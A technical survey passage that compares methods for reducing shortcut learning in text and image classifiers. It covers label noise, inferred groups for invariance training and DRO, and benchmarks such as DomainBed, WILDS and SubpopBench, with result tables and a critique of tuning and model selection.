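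Mislabelled examples are hard to filter out because they look like examples that conflict with the shortcut. If someone mistakenly labels a negative review containing "horror" and "tedious" as positive, the shortcut predicts "negative" and the label is "positive", just as with a correctly labelled positive review of a horror film. Extra weight on the correctly labelled review teaches the model to ignore "horror", but on the mislabelled one it teaches the model that "tedious" is praise.

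*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) describes this problem in methods that retrain a model's last layer on its errors. Among those errors, mislabelled examples from the large groups can outnumber correctly labelled ones from the small groups. Keeping only the examples with the highest loss makes this worse, since those are the most likely to have wrong labels. A loss function designed to resist label noise doesn't help either, because the model's predictions still differ from the wrong labels. The paper proposes correcting the labels before looking for errors.

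Paranjape and colleagues found a real example in CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair. They looked for very small groups with high error rates, and one of these groups showed a celebrity with ginger hair whom the dataset labels as blond. The model's correct answer, "not blond", counted as an error, so training for the worst group would push the model towards the wrong answer.

### One shortcut exposed, another left in place

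Even accurate labels and informative errors don't guarantee useful groups. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) give two conditions that groups must meet for invariance training, such as IRM, to remove the shortcuts. They assume that the core features and the shortcuts are independent given the label, as Clark and colleagues did for product of experts.

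They call one condition *falsity exposure*. Let *X<sub>sp</sub>* stand for all the shortcut features together and *h* for any function of them, such as the presence of a single word. For every *h*, the groups must satisfy

$$P(Y \mid h(X_{sp}), g) = P(Y \mid h(X_{sp}), g') \;\text{ for all groups } g, g' \quad \Longrightarrow \quad P(Y \mid h(X_{sp})) = P(Y)$$

If a shortcut is useful for predicting the label and works equally well in every group, invariance training can't distinguish it from a core feature, and the best model under the training objective will use it.

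Grouping examples by whether a model classifies them correctly can violate this condition when there are two shortcuts. Suppose "horror" points to the right label in 90% of 1,000 film reviews and "sequel" in 70%, and the two words are independent given the label.

| Words in the review | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "horror" and "sequel" | 315 | 15 |
| "horror" only | 135 | 35 |
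| "sequel" only | 35 | 135 |
| Neither | 15 | 315 |

A reference model that uses only these two words will follow "horror" whenever they point to different labels, because "horror" is more reliable. It gets 900 reviews right and 100 wrong. EIIL, which searches for the split on which the reference model is least invariant, would put the 900 in one group and the 100 in the other. "Horror" is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other, so invariance training rejects it. But "sequel" is right for 630 of the 900 reviews and 70 of the 100, which is 70% in both groups, so it looks as stable as a core feature and the model keeps it. Chen and colleagues proved this result for a general case with two yes-or-no shortcuts of unequal strength.

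### Groups with different mixes of labels

The other condition, *label balance*, requires the ratio between any two labels to be the same in every group. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL's split to MNLI, the ratio between two of the labels was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

Core features can look unstable when the share of each label differs between the guessed groups, as "tedious" did when the share of negative reviews differed between environments. Chen and colleagues proved that if the groups lack this label balance, a model that satisfies the invariance condition must still rely on the shortcuts.

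### Grouping by prediction instead of by error

Their own method, SCILL, is designed to meet both conditions:

1. Record the reference model's prediction for every training example, and start with all the examples in one group.
2. Test whether the predictions in the group still differ between the labels.
3. If they do, split the group at the median prediction and repeat the test on each half.
4. Give each example in group *g* with label *y* the weight *P*(*y*)/*P*(*y* | *g*), which evens out the labels across groups.
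5. Train a new model with the weighted loss and an invariance penalty.

SCILL thus groups examples for which the reference model makes similar predictions, whether or not those predictions are right. For the film reviews, the ideal groups are the four rows of the table above. Within a row, neither word helps to tell a negative review from a positive one. After weighting, the 315 negative and 15 positive reviews in the top row have equal total weight, so each positive review counts 21 times as much as each negative one. A negative review mislabelled as positive would get the same extra weight, so SCILL doesn't solve the problem of label noise.

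Chen and colleagues tested it on images of digits with two shortcuts, a colour that matched the label 90% of the time and a black patch whose position matched the label 70% of the time. Neither shortcut predicted the label in the test data. They also flipped a quarter of the labels, so the best possible score without shortcuts was 75%. For the HANS tests, they trained BERT on MNLI, with a reference model that used hand-built measures of word overlap. The table gives results with the IRM penalty and settings chosen on in-distribution data.

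| Method | Digits with two shortcuts | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 65.4% |
| EIIL with balanced labels | already balanced | 63.9% |
| SCILL without balanced labels | 51.0% | 64.3% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 69.1% |

Neither correction helps much by itself. An inaccurate reference model is also not the main cause of EIIL's failure, since invariance training on the digits scored only 50.7% even when the examples were split perfectly into majority and minority.

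SCILL beats EIIL on HANS with all four invariance penalties that Chen and colleagues tried. But SCILL lowers accuracy on MNLI from 84.1% to 82.8%, and Utama and colleagues had already reached 69.2% on HANS using product of experts with the same kind of reference model. SCILL makes invariance training about as good as this older, simpler method, and in this test both methods relied on someone knowing about word overlap.

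### A network that looks for the worst groups

Paranjape and colleagues wanted to find groups without such knowledge. Their method, AGRO (Adversarial Group discovery for Distributionally Robust Optimization), trains a small second network, the grouper, which gives each example a probability of belonging to each group. The grouper tries to make the worst groups as bad as possible while the classifier tries to improve them:

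$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\phi} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta, \phi)$$

Here θ and φ are the parameters of the classifier and the grouper, and *L<sub>g</sub>* is the average loss in group *g*, with each example weighted by its probability of belonging to *g*. The group weights *q<sub>g</sub>* add up to 1, and each can be at most 1/α times the group's share of the data. On MNLI, α was 0.2, so a group with 1% of the examples could get at most 5% of the weight. This cap limits the influence of a tiny group of mislabelled or odd examples.

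Training has five steps:

1. Divide the training data into several parts, or folds. Train a plain model on all but one fold and record its predictions on the fold left out. Repeat this for every fold.
2. Describe each example by that prediction, its label and two internal representations, one from the pretrained network and one from the network after fine-tuning.
3. Train the classifier briefly by ERM.
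4. Start the grouper from clusters of examples with similar representations, labels and predictions, then train it to raise the loss of the worst groups.
5. Train the classifier on the groups that result.

The clusters in step 4 matter because a grouper with random starting values may put every example in one group, which reduces the method to ERM. Paranjape and colleagues ran the last two steps only once because further rounds didn't improve the results.

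The folds solve the problem of too few errors, because each prediction comes from a model that wasn't trained on that example. But they don't remove label noise, since a model can't memorise a wrong label it wasn't trained on, so its predictions will differ from most wrong labels. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy fell when α was very small or the number of groups was large, probably because the worst groups then contained more noisy examples.

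The next table gives results for DeBERTa, a newer network than BERT. Except for Group DRO, the methods had no group labels, even for validation. Paranjape and colleagues list one row as EIIL, but on these large datasets they used the class labels as groups.

| Method | MNLI, average | MNLI, negation group | MNLI, overlap group | CivilComments, average | Toxic comments mentioning "Black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
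| ERM | 87.0% | 75.8% | 45.5% | 92.9% | 58.3% |
| JTT | 79.6% | 71.9% | 48.2% | 73.9% | 40.7% |
| GEORGE | 58.4% | 54.3% | 21.0% | 90.1% | 52.8% |
| Labels as groups | 86.4% | 76.1% | 47.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| AGRO | 85.3% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | 84.8% | 84.2% | 43.1% | 82.0% | 71.7% |

On MNLI, AGRO gained more than 6 points on both the negation and word-overlap groups. Group DRO, which had labels for the negation groups, gained 8.4 points on negation but lost 2.4 on word overlap, so even correct groups for one shortcut can leave another in place. On CivilComments, AGRO gained almost 14 points on toxic comments that mention Black people, but using the class labels (toxic or non-toxic) as groups gained 30, because toxic comments are rare there.

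The size of AGRO's gain on the negation group is uncertain. The gain was only 1.9 points with RoBERTa instead of DeBERTa. An appendix lists ERM's worst-group accuracy with DeBERTa as 84.8%, compared with 75.8% in the main results. If the higher figure were right, AGRO would be worse than ERM.

### Accuracy on other datasets

Paranjape and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons between group inference and ERM on text from new sources. They trained models on MNLI, SST's film-review sentences and Quora's question pairs. The EIIL column again uses labels as groups for MNLI and Quora, but the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the groups for SST.

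| Trained on | Tested on | ERM | GEORGE | EIIL | AGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Clues in one sentence | 80.3% | 78.3% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| | Logical inference | 88.5% | 81.8% | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| | Stress tests | 76.8% | 71.2% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| | HANS | 74.6% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 73.1% |
| | WANLI | 60.8% | 55.9% | 59.9% | 63.1% |
| | SNLI | 83.2% | 80.8% | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| | ANLI | 30.2% | 31.9% | 29.0% | 34.9% |
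| SST | Sentiment140 (tweets) | 88.6% | 83.7% | 54.0% | 85.2% |
| | SemEval (tweets) | 83.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 88.6% |
| | Yelp | 91.6% | 91.9% | 84.1% | 92.0% |
| | IMDb | 86.0% | 85.7% | 64.5% | 86.8% |
| | IMDb contrast set | 85.3% | 83.6% | 56.8% | 86.7% |
| | IMDb counterfactual reviews | 90.8% | 90.0% | 58.2% | 90.4% |
| Quora | PAWS | 38.1% | 30.9% | 43.7% | 41.8% |

On the seven inference tests, ERM averages 70.6%, GEORGE 66.7%, EIIL 69.2% and AGRO 71.9%. On the six sentiment tests, ERM averages 87.7%, GEORGE 87.3%, EIIL 64.9% and AGRO 88.3%. Only AGRO beats ERM, by 1.2 points on inference and 0.6 on sentiment.

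The reported 3.0% gain on natural language inference is an average of relative changes. About three-quarters of it comes from ANLI, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to 34.9%. Random guessing among the three labels would get about 33%. Without ANLI, the average gain is 0.7 points. AGRO improved accuracy on the overlap group within MNLI but did slightly worse than ERM on HANS.

The sentiment results are just as mixed. AGRO gained 4.7 points on one collection of tweets and lost 3.4 on the other. On PAWS, which pairs questions that use nearly the same words, it gained 3.7 points but still got fewer than half the answers right.

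### Does overfitting explain the losses?

Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the older methods overfit to noisy groups with high losses, and that their simple grouping rules fit the training data in ways that don't generalise. If the groups captured only quirks of one dataset, accuracy should hold up on new examples from that dataset and fall on other datasets. The table compares both changes in accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

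| Method | Trained on | Change on the same source | Average change on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | SST | −5.8 | −0.4 |
| GEORGE | Quora | −2.9 | −7.2 |
| EIIL | MNLI | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| EIIL | SST | −26.5 | −22.7 |
| EIIL | Quora | −8.4 | +5.6 |
| AGRO | MNLI | −1.7 | +1.2 |
| AGRO | SST | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| AGRO | Quora | +0.4 | +3.7 |

The explanation fits the results for GEORGE on the Quora questions and EIIL on MNLI, where each method lost more accuracy on other datasets than on the one it was trained on. It doesn't fit the sentiment results, because both methods lost more on new SST sentences than on other datasets. They could still be overfitting there, but to individual training examples, such as mislabelled ones, rather than to patterns that run through the whole dataset.

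EIIL's groups on MNLI were the three labels, so noisy groups can't explain why its HANS score fell by 7.5 points. Perhaps training for the worst label made the model more likely to answer "entailment", which would hurt it on the pairs where HANS tests word overlap.

The table omits GEORGE on MNLI because the reported scores don't seem to come from one model. A model that scored 58.4% on MNLI would be unlikely to score 80.8% on SNLI. The OOD scores may come from a version of GEORGE chosen with group labels, which scored 85.4% on MNLI. If so, GEORGE lost less than 2 points on MNLI and 3.9 on the other inference tests, which fits the overfitting explanation better.

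A more direct test would compare the model's loss on the inferred groups in the training data and in held-out data. A large gap would show that the model had memorised the training examples in those groups instead of learning to predict new ones.

It is also unclear whether AGRO's gains come from avoiding shortcuts. Graduate students who saw a few examples from a group could pick out another member 70% of the time, against 50% by chance, so the groups had some recognisable content. One group from MNLI contained contradictions with opposites such as "before" and "after", and another had contradictions with different numbers. A group from SST had sentences that start positively and turn negative. Opposites and conflicting numbers are real evidence of a contradiction, and a sentence that changes direction is hard to classify. Extra training on hard examples could improve accuracy without removing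 any shortcut.

### More precise groups

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, look for shortcuts in the differences between two datasets. Their method, GIC, needs a comparison set in which the groups have somewhat different proportions than in the training set. It trains a classifier to predict the value of the shortcut, *ŝ*, by solving

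$$\min_{w} \; H(y, \hat{s}) \; - \; \gamma \, \mathrm{KL}\big( P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat{s}) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{comparison}}(y \mid \hat{s}) \big)$$

where *w* are the classifier's parameters. *H* is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when *ŝ* predicts the label well in the training data. KL measures how much the relation between *ŝ* and the label differs between the two datasets, and γ sets its importance. Suppose "horror" points to the right label in 90% of the training reviews and 70% of the comparison reviews, while "tedious" is equally reliable in both. Both words help to lower *H*, but only "horror" raises the KL term. With γ = 0, the method reduces to ERM. A variant for unlabelled comparison data uses the model's internal representations in place of the labels.

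Each combination of label and predicted shortcut value then becomes a group. On CivilComments, GIC reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 58.6% for ERM, 67.0% for EIIL and 69.3% for JTT. Its average accuracy was 90.0%, against 92.1% for ERM. LISA, which blends training examples in a similar way but uses the true groups, scored 72.6% in the worst group, so inferring the groups barely lowered worst-group accuracy on this dataset.

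Part of GIC's lead over JTT and EIIL may come from the blending rather than from its guessed groups. Han and Zou separated the two effects on Waterbirds and CelebA by using the same training method with different guessed groups. Across four training methods, GIC's groups gave worst-group accuracy 0.3 to 8.8 points higher than groups based on an ordinary model's errors.

Precision in guessing groups matters more for some training methods than for others. On CelebA, GIC still often mistook women with short hair for men. Copying the examples it labelled as blond men would therefore add more blond women, who are already in the majority. These mistakes seem to do little harm when the training method is blending. GIC followed by blending scored 89.4% in the worst group, while LISA with the true groups scored 89.3%.

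These tests all use data from the same source as the training set, and Han and Zou used group labels in the validation data to decide when to stop training. GIC also can't detect a shortcut that is equally strong in both datasets. For example, negation words indicate a contradiction in both SNLI and MNLI, so comparing those two would reveal little about negation. A shortcut missed this way can survive training on GIC's groups, just as "sequel" survived EIIL's split.

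### Checking whether the classifier uses a feature

Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, adds a causal test. Language models write rules that describe patterns in texts, then edit those patterns out. A rule passes if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. For BERT on MNLI, removing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 8 points.

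A human reviewer checked 100 of the edited texts and found that the label was still correct for 94. But an edit often removes several patterns at once, so the measured drop may exaggerate the effect of any one of them.

The rule with the strongest link to its label failed the test on both BERT and RoBERTa. It covers pairs with a word such as "always" in the premise and one such as "never" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. This case is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it is true in general, because they had only 27 edited pairs for the rule. The average drop was 7.4 points, about the same as for negation, so the sample may have been too small to detect a real effect.

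The test also doesn't distinguish shortcuts from core features. On CivilComments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. But insults are often what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier should use them.

On sentiment data, the test was more useful for rejecting proposed rules. The rules listed words such as "awful" and "brilliant", and none passed, probably because the rest of an edited review still made its sentiment clear. Ravuru and Srivastava balanced the IMDb training data against such words anyway and retrained the final layer. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets and from 91.4% to 90.7% on Yelp, but rose from 87.8% to 89.0% on SST. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that correcting for features that aren't shortcuts can lower accuracy.

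Combining the rules with product of experts gave the best results on natural language inference. It raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa. On SNLI, both networks stayed within 0.2 points of ERM, whereas JTT had lowered their accuracy by 4.7 and 2.4 points. Rules that people can read and test thus avoided the losses that JTT's error sets caused on SNLI, but they did not improve accuracy there.

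## What do the large benchmarks find, and how much depends on tuning?

The researchers who proposed each method measured most of the gains described so far, and they also decided how thoroughly to tune ERM. Large benchmarks compare ERM with other methods using the same networks, data and number of tuning attempts. In these comparisons, no method reliably beats ERM on environments missing from the training data. Several methods beat ERM on rare groups that appear in the training data, but on text much of that advantage disappears when the validation data lack group labels.

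### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained models on all but one environment and tested them on the one left out, leaving out each environment in turn. The first version compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM and Group DRO. For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

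They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 models. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden environments.

| Data used to choose the model | ERM, all datasets | Best other method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
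| Examples from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the model was selected. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Earlier methods might also improve with these changes, but the eight they tested this way did not clearly outperform ERM.

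IRM's lead over ERM on Colored MNIST depends heavily on how researchers choose among trained models. IRM leads by 11.7 points when they select models using the test environment, but by only 2.1 points when they leave out each training environment in turn. The lead disappears when they use held-out examples from the training environments. In the training environments with a strong colour shortcut, models that use colour score best on held-out examples, so researchers who select this way end up with the versions of IRM that failed to remove the shortcut. Even when they select using the test environment, IRM's overall lead of 0.3 points comes entirely from Colored MNIST. It trails ERM by an average of 1.8 points on the other six datasets.

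Later work has questioned DomainBed's design more than its main result. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the protocol doesn't account for pretrained weights, which may leak information about the supposedly unseen test environment. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the environments in standard image benchmarks are not well separated. CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, does well on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because its training data included similar pictures. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites the strength of well-tuned ERM as the reason for building a new benchmark.

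### WILDS

DomainBed has no text datasets, and it includes tasks that few developers need, such as classifying cartoons with a model trained on photographs. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets with changes that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, cameras and customers. They compared ERM with IRM, Group DRO and CORAL, which penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of a network's features.

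Two of the datasets contain ordinary text and a third contains computer code. The Amazon task is to predict the star rating, from one to five, of reviews by people who don't appear in the training data. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so nine in ten reviewers get more accurate predictions. The code task is to predict the next token in a Python program from a repository that isn't in the training data.

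| Dataset | Measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Amazon | 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Python code | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

CivilComments is the only one of the ten datasets on which all three methods beat ERM, and the only one whose test groups all appear in the training data. Koh and colleagues attribute CORAL's and IRM's gains there to their implementation, which balanced the data by drawing extra examples from the small groups. On the other nine datasets, the only improvement over ERM was CORAL's 1.8-point gain on photographs of wild animals.

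The Amazon result is weak evidence about the effect of testing on new reviewers. ERM's average accuracy is 71.9%, 18 points above its accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer, but accuracy varies by a similar amount among reviewers who were in the training data. Some of that variation must also be chance, because each reviewer wrote a limited number of reviews.

Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which ERM's performance dropped substantially. They also tried Amazon reviews from other product categories and later years, and Yelp reviews from other users and later years, but left these out because performance held up. Gupta and colleagues similarly found small losses between review collections.

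### Four kinds of change in SubpopBench

*Change is Hard* presents SubpopBench, a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets that tests which kinds of change the methods can handle. It involved training more than 10,000 models. Seven of the datasets contain everyday images or chest X-rays with a known attribute, two contain images without a known attribute, and three are text datasets (MNLI, CivilComments and a set of clinical notes).

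The benchmark's creators describe an input *x* by its core features *x*<sub>core</sub> and its attributes *a*, such as whether a film review contains "horror". The probability of a label then splits into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

They assume that the first factor is the same in training and testing. The second changes if an attribute's link with the label changes, and the third if some labels become more common. This gives them four basic kinds of change, and most real datasets combine several.

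To see where each kind does harm, they used balanced data to train either the final classifier or the layers that produce the network's internal representation. The last two columns show the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Kind of change | Example with film reviews | Balanced classifier | Balanced representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | "Horror" goes with negative reviews in training only | +8.1 | −0.3 |
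| Attribute imbalance | Training has few horror reviews of either label | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | Training has few positive reviews | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalisation | Training has no horror reviews, but the test does | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A network trained with ERM on data with a spurious correlation usually learns the core features well enough, but its final classifier puts too much weight on the shortcut. Retraining only the last layer, as deep feature reweighting (DFR) does, can therefore work, unless the network never learned features that suit the new attribute.

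In the full comparison, methods also beat ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but mostly don't when the test attributes are new. Living17, where the test contains new subtypes of familiar animals, is an exception. The best method there reached 33.1%, compared with 27.7% for ERM. All the datasets with new attributes are images, so the benchmark doesn't directly test how the methods perform on, for example, comments about an identity that the training comments never mention.

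The results for text are weak even for familiar attributes. With no group labels in the training or validation data, DFR had the highest average worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, 66.2% against 59.9% for ERM. That lead comes entirely from four image datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA and two sets of chest X-rays). On the other eight, DFR trailed ERM by an average of 0.6 points. On MNLI, ERM scored 66.4% and no method exceeded 66.8%. On CivilComments, ERM scored 63.2% and the best method, a form of label reweighting, reached 68.6%. Another form of label reweighting scored only 59.3%, so a developer couldn't count on label reweighting to beat ERM.

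### Choosing a model step by step

Every method in these benchmarks has hyperparameters, and most networks get better and then worse on rare groups as training goes on. Model selection usually works like this:

1. Train the method with many combinations of hyperparameters.
2. Save copies of each model at several points during training.
3. Compute a score for every copy on the validation data.
4. Keep the copy with the best score and test it once.

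The result depends on the score in step 3. Suppose the two invented film review models are saved copies of the same method. Only Model A relies on "horror", and the validation reviews have the same mix as the training reviews.

| Score used | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 93.2% | 90% | A |
| Accuracy on the worst class | 93.2% | 90% | A |
| Accuracy on the worst group | 50% | 90% | B |

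Average accuracy favours models that use the shortcut, because the shortcut works for most validation reviews. Worst-group accuracy reveals when a model relies on it, but someone has to label the groups. Worst-class accuracy needs only the ordinary labels, but it doesn't help here because the shortcut fails equally often for positive and negative reviews.

Choosing a model by its worst-class accuracy can help when the worst group belongs to a rare class. Only 15% of the training pictures in CelebA show blond hair, so a model can have good average accuracy and still do badly on blond people, particularly blond men. Its low accuracy on the blond class would rule it out. SubpopBench compared several scores for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points lower worst-group accuracy was with each score than when training stopped at the best point for the worst group in the test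 data.

| Score used to stop training | CelebA | CivilComments | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| Mean accuracy over the classes | −4.4 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Average accuracy | −18.6 | −13.7 | −15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy needs no group labels and is a surprisingly good substitute on these datasets. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses it for comparisons without those labels. But the six datasets do not include MNLI. Its three labels are equally common, so there is less reason to expect worst-class accuracy to work there, as in the film review example.

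Choosing models by average validation accuracy can work. On Waterbirds, the method tested in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy this way, compared with 90.9% when group labels were available. The paper links this small loss to validation data that resemble the test data. If the shortcut is already weak in the validation set, a model that relies on it will have low average accuracy there.

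The two older benchmarks differ on which validation data works best. In DomainBed, validating on examples from the training environments led to better choices than validating on a whole held-out environment. In WILDS, validation data from new environments worked as well or better. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of environments may explain the difference. A new group of Amazon reviewers in WILDS probably resembles the next group, while in DomainBed success on cartoons is a poor guide to success on photographs.

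### How much of the gain comes from labelled validation groups

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses group labels only in the validation data, to choose its hyperparameters. Park and colleagues note that all the methods they compared, including those designed to work without group labels, rely on these labels to choose the final model.

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this contributes. They gave each method 50 random combinations of hyperparameters per dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the best model by either worst-group or average validation accuracy. These are the mean worst-group accuracies over MNLI, CivilComments, Waterbirds and CelebA:

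| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting classes | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

ERM gains 15.6 points from labelled validation groups alone, about twice Group DRO's lead over ERM in either column. When the validation groups are unlabelled, Group DRO and subsampling still beat ERM because they have the training group labels, but JTT goes from slightly ahead of ERM to 3.5 points behind. Weighting the classes equally beats JTT in both columns, although it is much simpler and also needs no group labels in training.

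The next table compares the gains over ERM that Liu and colleagues reported for JTT and Learning from Failure (LfF) with later results. The third column comes from Idrissi and colleagues, who didn't test LfF. The last column comes from SubpopBench, where models were chosen by worst-class accuracy.

| Method and dataset | Original comparison, labelled validation groups | Later comparison, labelled validation groups | Later comparison, no group labels |
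|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, MNLI | +4.7 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| JTT, CivilComments | +11.9 | +6.5 | −12.2 |
| LfF, MNLI | +2.3 | not tested | −9.1 |
| LfF, CivilComments | +1.4 | not tested | −21.0 |

Validation labels can't explain all of these differences. JTT's gain on MNLI had already disappeared in the third column, where it still had validation labels, and the studies define the CivilComments groups differently. But without group labels, neither method beats ERM on either text dataset, and that is when a developer would most want a method that guesses the groups.

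Labelled validation groups can be too small to be useful. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested corrections on image datasets with very few minority examples. On a version of CelebA, the best value of one hyperparameter was 6 on the test data but 1 on the validation data. If a validation group has ten examples, a single prediction changes its accuracy by 10 percentage points, so when many candidates are compared, the highest score may be due to chance.

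### The cost of tuning group inference

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, studied tuning in more detail with a benchmark called SpuCo. They compared ERM with methods that had group labels and methods that guessed the groups, on five main image datasets, and trained more than 5,000 models. Within the recommended hyperparameter ranges, the worst combination reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best one. Earlier researchers had taken poor published results on UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts at once, as a sign that the methods could not handle several shortcuts. Careful tuning improved on those results by 23% on average.

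Group inference takes especially heavy computation to tune because it has two stages. Each setting of the first stage produces different groups, and the developer must then train a second model, which has settings of its own, to find out whether the groups were any good. Joshi and colleagues estimate that this takes about 100 times as much computation as tuning other methods. They propose checking the guessed groups against a validation set with group labels and training the second model only for the best guesses. The accuracy of the guesses correlated strongly with final worst-group accuracy. This approach saves computing time but still requires group labels.

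They also tested the assumption that a model learns the shortcut before the task. In the SpuCoSun dataset, the model must recognise types of scene, each usually paired with a particular kind of object. In the easy version, recreational scenes come with golf balls. In the hard version, they come with golf balls, basketballs or tennis balls, a shortcut that takes a network longer to learn. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

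| Method | Groups | Quickly learned shortcut | Slowly learned shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | Guessed | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | Guessed | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | Guessed | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Balancing | Labelled | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Labelled | 64.7% | 65.5% |

SPARE clusters a model's outputs early in training. Like JTT, it does worse when the network learns the shortcut slowly, because the early model then relies partly on core features and its mistakes are less informative. EIIL doesn't fit this explanation, since it did slightly better on the hard version and matched Group DRO. All the methods' gains come with lower average accuracy. On the hard version, ERM averaged 96.0%, JTT 88.8% and the others between 76% and 80%.

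Such comparisons take a lot of computation even without group inference. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tuned every method separately on each dataset, which took more than 10,000 hours on high-end processors. The paper notes that many earlier studies kept the main training settings fixed for all baselines and datasets. If those settings suit the new method better than ERM, part of the reported gain comes from the settings.

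### Accuracy in the worst group against other measures

A method can beat others on worst-group accuracy but do worse on other measures. In SubpopBench, for example, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in the worst class. Suppose 110 of 1,000 comments are toxic. One filter catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless comments, which makes 66 correct flags and about 18 false ones. A second filter catches 80% but wrongly flags 10%, which makes 88 correct flags and 89 false ones. The second filter's accuracy on toxic comments is 20 points higher, but its precision is 50%, compared with 79% for the first.

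Which filter is better depends on what happens to flagged comments. If a moderator reads them all, the second filter may be worth the extra work. If the website deletes them automatically, it will delete about five times as many harmless comments with the second filter as with the first. A ranking by worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show this difference.

Better training also doesn't ensure that a model's uncertainty is reliable in the worst group. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied image classifiers that output a set of possible labels, which should contain the true one at a stated rate. With a single threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the true label for 89% of all images but only 51% of images in the worst group. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap for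 every training method they tried, including ordinary training.

### Do the benchmarks measure the same thing?

If benchmarks all measured how well a method avoids shortcuts, they should rank the methods similarly. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* found large disagreements between rankings in the published results of both SubpopBench and WILDS. For example, DFR came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts.

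Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the NICO++ score is the accuracy on the worst of about 350 groups, each with 50 test pictures. The ranking also depends on which labels the methods had. In SubpopBench's results without group labels, DFR comes first on both datasets, though its standard deviation on NICO++ is 3.8 points.

The researchers propose that a useful benchmark should pass three tests. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks in which the shortcut causes similar difficulty should rank methods similarly. They measure that difficulty by

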